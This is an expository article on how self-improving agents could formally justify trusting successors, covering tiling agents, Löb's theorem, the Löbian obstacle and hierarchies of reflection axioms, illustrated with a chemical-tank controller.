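# How self-improving agents can trust the successors they build: limited reflection, reflection axioms and modular design

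## What an agent needs to know before it builds a successor

A self-improving agent pursues a goal and can also change its own program or build other systems to pursue the goal for it. The changed agent, or the new system, is its successor. The theory of self-improving agents is about the grounds on which an agent could approve a successor. These grounds have to be good, because a mistaken approval affects everything the successor does and every later successor it builds.

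Much of the formal work on this question comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Their simplest model had a problem that comes from mathematical logic, and much of the later research tries to get around it.

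### Changing oneself and building another

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent editing its own code differs only superficially from an engineer building a machine. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings, and smaller than they are. To such an agent, its future self is another object in the environment, whose behavior depends on what the agent does now. Keeping its own goals fixed over time is then much the same task as making sure that a new machine shares them. Ordinary learning poses the same problem, since an agent that learns for many years may become far more capable than it was when it made its plans.

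An agent that rewrites itself already has its goal in some form and can copy it, but someone who builds a new agent must first state what they want, which Demski and Garrabrant treat as a separate hard problem. The work on successors mostly sets that problem aside and assumes the goal is an exact sentence.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that this step matters for AI in particular because people may never design a superintelligent system directly. People may instead design a generally intelligent system that builds or becomes a superintelligent one, and the outcome would then depend on how well the initial system reasoned about its successor. Soares and Fallenstein also doubt that present program verification methods would extend to such systems. These methods could show that a military drone obeys its rules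 of engagement, but an AI general commanding a whole war would have far more room to devise strategies that nobody had considered.

A simpler case has the same structure. A controller runs the cooling valve of a chemical tank, and its goal, G, is that the tank stays below 100 °C at all times. It reads the thermometer once a second, predicts what each available valve setting would do, and picks one. A second, faster controller takes a thousand readings a second and predicts further ahead. The old controller can hand over the valve, but after that it has no influence on the tank. The new controller might keep the tank below 100 °C during a sudden surge of heat that the old one couldn't handle, but if the new controller has a flaw, nothing will be left to correct it.

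### Trust without prediction

Soares and Fallenstein point out that the old controller cannot, in general, check the new one by working out what it would do in each situation and whether the tank would stay cool. If the old controller could compute all of those responses, it could set the valve the same way itself. The new controller would then be no more capable than the old one, and there would be no reason to hand over.

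Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this observation the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict what minds smarter than their own will do. Under this principle, a theory of self-improvement should allow an agent to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions.

The argument supports the claim that the old controller could not reproduce the new one's decisions in advance for every possible temperature curve. This is slightly weaker than the slogan "one cannot predict a smarter agent", since the old controller could perhaps reproduce any single decision, given a minute to retrace what the new one does in a millisecond. The weaker claim is enough for the principle.

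People already rely on this kind of trust. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, and they concluded from this that it would try to win and do so effectively. Demski and Garrabrant give the everyday example of a driver who plans the route to a new city before setting out but leaves the individual steps to their future self.

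In a formal model, the principle means that the agent may refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for every" and "there is". The old controller may reason that every valve setting the new controller chooses will keep the tank below 100 °C, but it may not base its approval on a list of the settings the new controller will choose at each minute.

The standard theory of rational choice does not accommodate this restriction well. In that theory an agent maximizes expected utility: it averages the values of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. The textbook version also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. An omniscient controller that has read the new controller's program therefore knows every valve setting the program will produce.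 Demski and Garrabrant observe that for such an agent, believing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing in advance exactly which policy that self will follow. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Vingean reflection, by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, accordingly holds that expected utility maximization fails to reflect the principle, and reviews work on agents that reason about their successors by formal proof.

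### Why researchers began with proof

An agent that cannot foresee its successor's actions needs general knowledge that covers cases it has not examined. A proof can provide such knowledge. For example, someone who has proved that the square of every even number is divisible by four does not need to compute each square to check.

Soares and Fallenstein also draw on engineering, where people often turn to formal logic when they want extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software. They suggest that an agent about to build something smarter than itself might want comparable assurance for that step, even if most of its thinking were less formal. A grant abstract from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has funded AI safety research, similarly says that agents built for high reliability would probably keep a capacity for formal deduction and use it where it fits, for instance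 to reason about other programs and future versions of themselves.

Fallenstein and Soares thought advanced AI was unlikely to run on proofs alone, but they defended proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. A MIRI researcher quoted in a document from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote that practical advanced systems will almost certainly not be logic-based. The researchers were betting that difficulties found in the exact setting would reappear in less exact ones. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of them did reappear in early systems that combine logic with probability.

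Interest in the exact setting has since shrunk. An entry on *Löb's theorem* at the forum LessWrong tentatively dates MIRI's main effort to 2011–2016. According to the entry, the topic became less important after the discovery of the Garrabrant inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats proof-based agents as the historical setting and studies expected-utility maximizers instead. But proof has also found new advocates. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues that language models can now write changes to a self-modifying system together with proofs that the changes are acceptable, while a small trusted program checks the proofs.

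### Theories, proofs and reflection axioms

A theory is a set of axioms with rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. One axiom is x + 0 = x. Some textbooks, including *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, use "theory" to mean all the sentences that follow from the axioms, but this difference does not affect the theorems. A tank controller would need a theory that contains PA and adds axioms about valves, pumps and heat.

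A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. Here is a compressed proof in PA that 1 + 1 = 2, where next(n) means the number after n: 1 + 1 = next(1 + 0) = next(1) = 2. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it takes great ingenuity, and a slow machine can check a proof that a fast machine found.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A theory with the axioms "the valve is open" and "the valve is not open" is inconsistent, and it proves every sentence by the ordinary rules of logic, including "the tank stays below 100 °C".

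Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. If PA is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "the pump never fails". But if the pump does sometimes fail, the enlarged theory is unsound, and a controller that relies on it may overheat the tank even if its proofs contain no errors.

Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers. "There is a proof of φ" then becomes a statement about numbers, which PA can express using a formula called the provability predicate. We write □φ for "φ is provable". For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true, and PA proves it. When several theories are involved, a subscript shows which one is meant, so □<sub>T</sub>φ means "T proves φ". The sentence □φ is always about the existence of a proof, even when φ is about a tank.

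A reflection axiom has the form □φ → φ, which says that if a theory T proves φ, then φ is true. One instance is "if T proves that setting 7 keeps the tank below 100 °C, then setting 7 keeps the tank below 100 °C". Anyone who believes that T is sound will accept every sentence of this form. The question for a self-improving agent is whether T can prove these sentences too.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

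Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). In symbols, such a theory T does not prove ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The theorem gives no reason to suspect that T is inconsistent. A stronger theory may well prove that T is consistent, but the same limit applies to the stronger theory.

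Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 concerns reflection axioms:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Demski and Garrabrant state Löb's theorem in its internal form, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. By Löb's theorem, a theory T can prove □φ → φ only where it already proves φ. This is surprising, because one would expect a sound theory to prove □φ → φ for every φ, as a modest statement of its own reliability. For example, if T has no proof that setting 7 keeps the tank cool, then T also has no proof of the conditional "if T proves that setting 7 keeps the tank cool, it does".

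*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a primer by Patrick LaVictoire, derives Gödel's theorem from Löb's in a few lines, using the sentence 2 + 2 = 5. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, so within PA "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved that conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5 and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove even that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable.

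Theorems about arithmetic are relevant to agents because of self-reference. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced LaVictoire's primer on Löb's theorem, describes the theorem as illustrating what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. A controller does this when it reasons about its own later decisions.

### The proof-based criterion for action

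Under the criterion that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied, the agent performs an action b only if the theory T proves b → G, meaning that b leads to the goal G. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the same design and contrasts it with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's plan for a self-rewriting program. The Gödel machine also searches for proofs, but it tries to prove that switching to a new program has the higher expected utility.

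The criterion is attractive because it is easy to show that it works. Suppose that T is sound and the agent does b. Then b → G is true because T proves it, and b is true because the agent does it. Therefore G is true. If the agent finds no proof, it does nothing, so the design needs a harmless fallback. For the tank, this could be opening the valve fully and halting production.

All of this depends on soundness, because a proof removes doubt about the reasoning but not about the premises. For a factory controller, soundness requires its axioms about pumps and valves to be true. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that predictions about future observations depend on assumptions about prior probabilities, and that even computing correlations assumes the agent's memory is reliable.

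The criterion also permits actions without ranking them, and using proofs to rank them can mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that the $5 is better, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes P true, since a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. The agent can carry out this reasoning in its own theory, so the theory proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, the theory also proves P, so the agent takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

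An agent that checks only whether an action achieves G cannot go wrong in quite this way, because if its theory is sound, any action it takes does achieve G. But its notion of success is crude, since it considers only whether the tank stays below 100 °C. Demski and Garrabrant note that the results on trusting successors cover only limited decision procedures like this, which aim for a threshold rather than the best outcome.

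Handing over the valve is an action, so the criterion applies to it. The old controller may hand over only if T proves "if this controller hands over, the tank stays below 100 °C". By the Vingean principle, the proof has to start from the new controller's design rather than a list of its valve settings. By reading the program, the old controller can establish that the new one will change the valve only after finding a proof that the change is safe. It still needs a guarantee that, for every change b the new controller might make, whatever the new controller proves about the valve is true.

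*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) identifies this as the point where delegation becomes harder than action. An agent that approves a single action has to accept only one judgement, but an agent that delegates must affirm in advance that any judgement the second agent might reach is correct. The paper argues that the problem becomes much easier if the second agent may only think and not act. The faster controller would then send its proofs to the old one, which would check them and turn the valve itself. This is safe as long as the old controller can act in time, but the reason for the handover was that it is sometimes too slow.

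Soares and Fallenstein describe the argument an agent would ideally use to justify a full handover, which is that the successor reasons as the agent does, the agent's reasoning is sound, and so the successor's reasoning is sound. If the agent and its successor both use the theory T, the step from "the successor has proved it" to "it is true" requires T to prove its own reflection axioms, which Löb's theorem rules out in general.

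## Why an agent cannot prove that an equally strong successor reasons soundly

The old controller's argument for handing over the valve fails, though it looks nearly complete. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state it formally, which shows exactly where it goes wrong.

### The argument for a handover

Let H be the sentence "the old controller hands over the valve". Let b be any schedule of valve settings that the new controller might adopt, and also write b for the sentence "the new controller adopts schedule b". Both controllers use a consistent theory T, and the goal G is still that the tank stays below 100 °C at all times. The old controller may hand over only if T proves H → G.

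Reading the program gives the old controller a fact about the new one's design, which T can prove:

If H, then for every b: b → □(b → G).

The new controller adopts a schedule only if T proves that the schedule leads to G. This satisfies the Vingean principle because b appears only inside "for every".

The old controller needs a slightly different statement, a claim about safety:

If H, then for every b: b → G.

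T also needs the premise that the new controller's fallback is harmless, in case that controller never finds a proof. From this premise and the safety claim, T proves H → G, and the handover can go ahead.

The design fact and the safety claim differ by one box. To remove it, T has to prove, for every b,

□(b → G) → (b → G).

This is the reflection axiom for the sentence b → G. If T had it, the rest of the proof would be easy. Suppose the handover takes place and the new controller adopts b. By the design fact, T proves b → G, so by the reflection axiom, b → G is true. Since the new controller adopts b, G follows.

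Requiring the old controller to trust the proof only when the handover happens and the new controller adopts b is equivalent to the original requirement. G is already conditional on b in the reflection axiom, and the new controller cannot adopt a schedule unless the handover has happened.

By Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection axiom for b → G only if T proves b → G. So if T proved this axiom for every b, it would prove that every schedule leads to G, including "keep the valve shut all day". The new controller could then find a proof for any schedule, so its safety check would not exclude any of them.

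Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's short reference entry *Tiling Agents* describes it as an agent's inability to trust later agents with the same axioms, in the sense of formally proving that whatever they conclude will be true.

The difficulty also affects agents that compare payoffs. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a post from the Alignment Forum, each agent in a sequence can continue, quit or explode. The agent checks pairs of actions and payoffs, starting with the highest payoff, and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least the paired payoff. If it finds no proof, it takes a default action. Sensible agents would continue indefinitely, but to do so each must rely on the next, which also reasons in PA. The post begins with a case in which this reliance fails, and suggests that such agents would need shortcuts that exploit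 Löb's theorem.

### A proof of Löb's theorem

Gödel studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Löb answered three years later that PA proves every such sentence. If PA proves that B is equivalent to □B, then it proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

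The proof uses three facts about the provability predicate, which logicians call the derivability conditions. Here A and B are any sentences.

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite object, so T can verify that it exists.
- **D2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone who has a proof of A → B and a proof of A can join them into a proof of B.
- **D3.** T proves □A → □□A. This is D1 carried out inside T.

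The proof also needs a self-referring sentence. Gödel's diagonal lemma states that for any property that T can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. For a given φ, the lemma supplies a sentence L such that T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines:

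1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by D2.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 3, 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from line 8 and the definition of L.
10. □L, from line 9 by D1.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, true or false. They show that a proof of L would give a proof of φ, which is harmless as long as T has no proof of L. But the assumption in line 7 lets us infer φ from "φ is provable". This gives line 8, which is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.

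Let φ be the false sentence 0 = 1. If T proved all its own reflection axioms, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by line 11 it would prove 0 = 1. T also proves that 0 and 1 are different, so it would be inconsistent. The same happens with any sentence that T can refute. If a sentence is false but T cannot refute it, as might be the case for a claim about a pump that T's axioms don't fully describe, T may remain consistent but would be unsound.

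The result is easier to accept if we separate proof from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many logics of knowledge "if one knows A, then A is true" is among the most important principles, but the corresponding principle for provability, □A → A, is not a general law of provability logic. An agent that describes its successor as *knowing* that a schedule is safe has therefore already assumed what it needed to prove, since it can only tell from the successor's program that the successor will have a proof.

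A theorem that R. Solovay proved in 1976 leaves little room for T to prove some other general principle about its own proofs that would serve the same purpose. The theorem covers principles written with □ and the ordinary connectives, such as "and", "not" and "if". Every such principle that PA proves in all its instances follows from propositional logic, D1, D2 and the internal form of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the result extends to many other theories, as long as they contain enough arithmetic and prove no false sentences of a certain simple kind. The theorem does not cover principles that use quantifiers, but the instances of a general trust principle would still be reflection axioms, and Löb's theorem applies to each of those.

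### Three valve settings and an open-ended set

The obstacle does not prevent every handover. Suppose the new controller can only hold the valve at setting 5, 6 or 7. Even in a surge, the chemical reaction produces at most 40 kilowatts of heat. Whenever the tank is above 80 °C, the three settings remove at least 45, 55 and 70 kilowatts respectively. The tank starts at 80 °C. From these facts T can prove:

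- If the new controller holds setting 5, then G.
- If the new controller holds setting 6, then G.
- If the new controller holds setting 7, then G.
- If H, then the new controller holds one of these settings.

Together these give H → G, so the old controller may hand over control. It has not relied on any proof the new controller might find. A new controller that picked settings at random would also have passed, since every available choice is safe. The handover may still be worthwhile, because a better controller might save coolant.

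Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because T already proves "if the new controller holds setting 5, then G", and so also proves the reflection axiom for that sentence. The axiom is true, but adding it to T would not let T prove anything new.

Now suppose that the new controller can adopt any schedule it can describe, however long. It might close the valve for ten minutes when it expects the reaction to slow down, or chill the tank before a surge. There are infinitely many schedules, and some of them would boil the tank. If the old controller is given a proof that a particular schedule is safe, it can check the proof and accept the conclusion. It needs no reflection axiom to do this, because the conclusion is then proved in T itself. But at the handover, the schedules and proofs do not exist yet. The old controller knows only that the new one will have a safety proof for any schedule it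 adopts.

Suppose T's axioms about heat imply that the schedule "keep the valve shut throughout a surge" overheats the tank. T surely has no proof that this schedule is safe, but T cannot prove that it has no such proof, just as PA cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable. Reasoning within T, the old controller therefore cannot rule out that the new controller will one day find a contradiction in T, derive from it that the schedule is safe, and adopt it.

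An engineer who trusts T would not worry about this. One who thought T might contain a contradiction would have no reason to let the old controller run the valve either, since it relies on the same proofs. The situation is awkward because the old controller already acts on T's proofs one at a time, yet cannot approve another system that does the same.

If T is consistent, it can decode any particular number n and prove that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. It cannot prove this for all n at once, because that would be a proof of its own consistency. Similarly, the old controller can check any one schedule and its proof, but T proves no general statement that covers all the proofs the controller has not seen.

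The derivation also depends on the agent requiring proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They add that he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors.

### Simulating the successor or restricting its actions

The old controller could avoid the reflection axiom by running the new controller's program on every possible sequence of temperature readings and proving each resulting schedule safe. This is logically sound and may be practical for a very simple successor, but it is hopeless for the tank. If the thermometer distinguishes 1,000 temperatures and the new controller takes 1,000 readings a second, one second of operation allows 1,000 to the power of 1,000 different sequences, a number with 3,001 digits. The old controller could reduce the work by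 grouping similar sequences, but if it could predict every decision, it would not need the new controller. The simulation would also have to include any successors that the new controller builds.

An easier method is to restrict the new controller to actions that the old one has approved in advance, as with settings 5, 6 and 7. The approved set can be infinite. For example, T can prove in one general argument that the tank stays cool under any schedule that always removes at least as much heat as the reaction produces. The old controller could then allow all of these infinitely many schedules and have the program reject everything else. The obstacle arises when the only reason to believe an action safe is that the successor will have proved it so, not merely because there are infinitely many actions to choose from.

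This restriction excludes some of the actions that were the reason for building a successor. Closing the valve for ten minutes before a predicted lull breaks the rule because heat production briefly exceeds heat removal, even though the schedule as a whole may be safe. The new controller may even have a proof that the schedule is safe, but the restriction prevents it from acting on that proof. The more inventive the successor is compared with its builder, the more good actions fall outside any list the builder could approve.

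In such cases, Amin's proposal for self-modifying software instead requires each modification to come with its own proof. The obstacle does not prevent checking proofs one by one, but the checker must remain in place after the handover and work fast enough not to slow the successor down.

### Restricting the theory to a finite world

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes to avoid the Löbian obstacle by giving up theories about infinite sets. It starts from a physical estimate that the universe can have at most 2^(10^124) different states over the next trillion years. A theory about a finite domain can in principle replace each "for every" with a list of cases, so it can settle every question it can state, and it is consistent. It cannot express the usual sentence asserting a theory's consistency, because that sentence refers to all proofs, however long. The book concludes that Gödel's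 second theorem, and therefore the Löbian obstacle, does not apply to such theories.

The proposal avoids the theorem but can require a great deal of computation. As the book acknowledges, an agent may lack the resources to go through all the cases. It would then have to search for ordinary proofs, and it would be unable to settle some questions. The old controller probably couldn't settle whether the new controller will ever overheat the tank. Answering that by listing every state of the new controller and the tank amounts to simulating both.

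PA can avoid the problem in a similar way, with a similar drawback. For any sentence φ and any fixed length N, say a million symbols, PA proves "if φ has a proof of at most N symbols, then φ". If such a proof exists, PA proves φ, and otherwise PA can confirm that none exists by checking every string of up to N symbols. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent the old controller from trusting a successor that uses only proofs of at most N symbols. But with this method, the old controller has to search through every proof the new one could find, which is much more work than choosing the valve settings itself.

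The finite proposal also concentrates on whether the successor's theory is *consistent*, whereas a handover requires it to be *sound*.

### Changing the test that the successor applies

Another idea is to replace "T proves" with some other standard, such as "T has verified" or "T endorses". This doesn't help if the new predicate still satisfies the derivability conditions, because Löb's theorem holds for every predicate that does, not only for the standard provability predicate (see the entry *Löb's theorem*).

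Using a standard that violates D2 or D3 does not help an agent that wants all the reflection axioms. Write □ for the new standard, and use the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence K that T proves equivalent to ¬□K. The reflection axiom for K is □K → K. With this axiom, T can prove that if □K held, K would be true, and so □K would not hold. T therefore proves ¬□K, which is equivalent to K, so T proves K. By D1, T also proves □K, which contradicts ¬□K. Since this argument uses neither D2 nor D3, the new standard would have to exclude some of what T proves, or the agent would have to give up some of the reflection axioms.

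A different approach keeps the usual notion of proof and loosens the criterion for action. Suppose that a schedule b passes the test C(b) if b leads to G, or if T proves that b passes the test. This is meant to admit schedules that are safe, provably safe, provably provably safe, and so on. But T can prove □C(b) → C(b) directly from the definition, so by Löb's theorem, T proves C(b) for every b. An agent that used this test could approve keeping the valve shut all day without considering heat.

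Requiring the number of layers of proof to be finite prevents this collapse. The agent then accepts b if T proves b → G, or proves that T proves it, or proves this through any other finite number of layers. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that such an agent acts safely. The problem returns when the agent tries to approve a successor that uses the same test. The agent can prove that each schedule the successor adopts will have some finite number of layers, but not which number. To approve the successor, it would have to infer "there is such a number" from "T proves that there is such a number", which again requires a reflection axiom.

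### Adding an axiom that T is sound

The people who build the old controller believe that T is sound, so the most direct response is for them to add every reflection axiom for T to T itself. Call the enlarged theory T′. If T is sound, all the new axioms are true, so T′ is sound as well.

T′ proves that T's proofs are trustworthy, but the old controller now reasons in T′, and so would an equally strong successor. To approve that successor, the controller would have to prove the reflection axioms for T′ within T′. The axioms the builders added cover only proofs in T, not proofs that use those axioms. Löb's theorem applies to T′ just as it did to T.

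The builders might try to close the gap with axioms that refer to the finished theory. The diagonal lemma lets them define a theory T* whose axioms are those of T plus, for every φ, "if T* proves φ, then φ". This theory has all its own reflection axioms, so it is inconsistent by the proof above. It proves both that the tank stays below 100 °C under every schedule and that the tank boils, and a controller that relied on it could justify anything.

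The builders can therefore safely add only the axioms about T. An agent that reasons in T′ can use them to justify building a successor that reasons in T, but the successor's theory is then weaker than the agent's own.

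## Finite levels of reflection and the number of successors they allow

An agent with a limited number of levels of reflection can build successors, but each one uses up a level. If the builders add reflection axioms three times, the agent can start a line of three successors, each reasoning in a weaker theory than the one before. The last successor can still use all of ordinary arithmetic, but it cannot approve another general reasoner like itself.

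### The levels and their axioms

Let T(0) be PA, and let T(n+1) be T(n) together with the reflection axioms for T(n), where n is the reflection depth. A tank controller's theory would also include axioms about valves and heat, which stay the same at every level. If T(0) is sound, so is every later level. Each level is stronger than the one below it, because T(n+1) proves that T(n) is consistent and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T(n) cannot.

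Reflection axioms come in different strengths. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, distinguish a local and a uniform kind. Builders who want to say something in favor of a theory T therefore have three options, starting with the weakest:

- **Consistency.** T does not prove 0 = 1.
- **Local reflection.** □φ → φ, with a separate axiom for each sentence φ.
- **Uniform reflection.** For every x, □φ(x) → φ(x), with one axiom for each formula φ(x). A single axiom covers all values of x.

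The old controller does not know which schedule the new one will adopt, so it needs a single sentence that begins "for every b". Uniform reflection gives that sentence directly, whereas local reflection gives a separate axiom for each schedule, and a proof can use only finitely many of them.

A consistent theory can still be unsound, but if a successor's theory is consistent and contains PA, an agent handing over to that successor can rely on every Π<sub>1</sub> sentence the theory proves. A Π<sub>1</sub> sentence says that every number has some property that a computer can check in a bounded number of steps. If the theory proved a false Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, some number would be a counterexample, and PA could verify it. The theory would then prove both the sentence and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.

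Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, uses this fact to show that an agent with a Π<sub>1</sub> goal needs to prove only that its successor's theory is consistent. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", if a computation can settle whether the world still exists at a given time. The goal for the tank has the same form if a computation can settle the temperature at each second and whether the controller has adopted a given schedule. "Every batch is eventually finished" does not have this form, since an unfinished batch might still be finished later. Consistency is not enough for a goal like that, so the levels T(n) below use uniform reflection.

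### An agent at level 3

Suppose the old controller reasons in T(3) and the new one in T(2). The new controller's program gives the old one this design fact:

If H, then for every b: b → □<sub>T(2)</sub>(b → G).

T(3) also has the axiom

For every b: □<sub>T(2)</sub>(b → G) → (b → G).

Together they give the safety claim:

If H, then for every b: b → G.

If the new controller's fallback is harmless, T(3) proves H → G, and the old controller may hand over the valve. Löb's theorem does not block this proof, because the box refers to proofs in T(2) and the argument takes place in T(3).

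The level-2 controller can license a level-1 controller in the same way, and that one can license a controller at level 0. The level-3 agent does not have to examine these later handovers, because giving the valve to a level-1 controller is one of the actions b open to the level-2 controller, and the safety claim covers all of those actions. The level-3 agent could also build a level-1 or level-0 controller directly, since T(3) contains the reflection axioms for T(1) and T(0). It could build a hundred level-2 controllers for a hundred tanks, because the depth limits only the number of generations.

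The controller at level 0 has no reflection axioms, so it faces the Löbian obstacle. It can still license a device that chooses among settings approved in advance, or one that uses only proofs up to a fixed length. PA also proves the reflection axioms of some weaker theories, such as those that restrict induction to formulas below a fixed complexity. But the level-0 controller cannot license a successor that would act on whatever PA proves.

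At each handover the successor loses some theorems. For example, T(3) proves that T(2) is consistent, but T(2) does not. The successor keeps everything that PA proves and all the axioms about valves and heat. It may also have better sensors and a faster proof search, so it may control the tank far better than its builder, even though its theory is weaker.

The builder can also pass on particular conclusions. Suppose T(3) proves a sentence ψ that T(2) does not prove, and the level-3 agent gives its successor ψ as an extra axiom. If T(2) with ψ proves φ, then T(2) alone proves ψ → φ. By reflection, ψ → φ is true. T(3) proves ψ, so φ is also true, and the agent can approve the successor with the extra axiom. The same argument works for any finite number of extra axioms. It fails for the full, infinite set of reflection axioms for T(2), because a successor with all of them would be reasoning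 in T(3).

### How long a finite supply lasts

Builders can easily make n very large, since one short rule generates all the levels. Suppose a controller treats continuing to run as a handover to a later self, and renews its approval with every reading it takes, a thousand times a second. It would use about 32 billion levels a year, so a trillion levels would last about 32 years. If the factory replaced its controller only once a year, it would never reach the limit in practice.

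A Π<sub>1</sub> goal allows even more successors. Let C(0) be PA, and let C(n+1) be C(n) plus the axiom that C(n) is consistent. For such a goal, an agent that reasons in C(n+1) can license a successor that reasons in C(n). An agent at level T(1) can license a first successor that reasons in C(n) for any finite n, because T(1) proves each C(n) consistent. The consistency of C(0) is one of T(1)'s reflection axioms. Now suppose T(1) has proved that C(0) through C(n) are consistent. C(n+1) is PA plus these consistency statements. If C(n+1) were inconsistent, PA would prove that at least one of the statements is false, and by reflection at least one would be false. But T(1) has proved them all, so C(n+1) is also consistent. One level of reflection therefore allows any finite number of handovers, as long as the agent fixes the number in advance.

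When the number of levels is finite, an agent at level 40 can adopt an improvement to its own design that an agent at level 0 cannot, even if both have found the improvement and have the same goal and evidence. The builders also have to choose the number of levels before anyone knows how many improvements there will be to make.

### Levels beyond the finite

Builders can put off that choice by going past the finite levels. Ordinals continue the counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, and then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Let T(ω) be the theory that contains every T(n). An agent at level ω has reflection axioms for each T(n), so it can license a successor at any finite level.

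The agent must choose the number when it builds the successor. To leave the number open, it would need general reflection axioms that cover all the T(n) at once. But a proof in T(ω) uses only finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some T(n). The general axioms would thus amount to reflection axioms for T(ω), which T(ω) cannot prove. An agent at level ω+1 has these axioms. It can license a successor at level ω, and that successor can choose a number later, when it knows more about how many rebuilds it will need.

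Higher ordinals let the agents postpone the choice more often, which gives later agents more say over the length of the line. From ω+ω, an agent can choose a successor at level ω+n for any n. There can then be n handovers before the line reaches ω, where the agent has to choose a finite number. The line still has to end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, a property that logicians call well-foundedness. For example, a line that starts at ω+2 might pass through ω+1 and ω and then drop to a million, which leaves at most a million further handovers.

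### Why large ordinals are hard to name

To reason at an infinite level, an agent needs a program that lists the axioms of its theory. The program needs a presentation of the ordinal, which is a procedure for listing the stages and deciding which of any two comes first. Pakhomov and colleagues stress that the resulting theory depends on the presentation as well as on the ordinal.

Alan Turing introduced such progressions of theories in 1939. He proved that for every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, repeating local reflection along some presentation of ω+1 yields a theory that proves it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence that nobody has proved or refuted. If it is true, some theory at level ω+1 proves it.

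The proof depends on how the levels below ω are presented. A program meant to list them also checks one even number at each stage. As long as it finds no counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, it lists the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it finds one, it lists the level just above the whole sequence instead. In that case the theory at "ω" would include a statement of its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. The theory at ω+1 has the consistency of the theory at ω as an axiom, so it proves that there is no counterexample.

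This gives an agent no new grounds for trust, because the agent would have to know that Goldbach's conjecture is true before it could know that the program lists the levels up to ω.

Turing conjectured that progressions of local reflection could reach every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962 Solomon Feferman refuted this but showed that it holds for uniform reflection. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, his construction needs no ordinal above ω^(ω^(ω+1)). They also found sharper bounds, including that a suitable presentation of ω+1 is enough for any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …".

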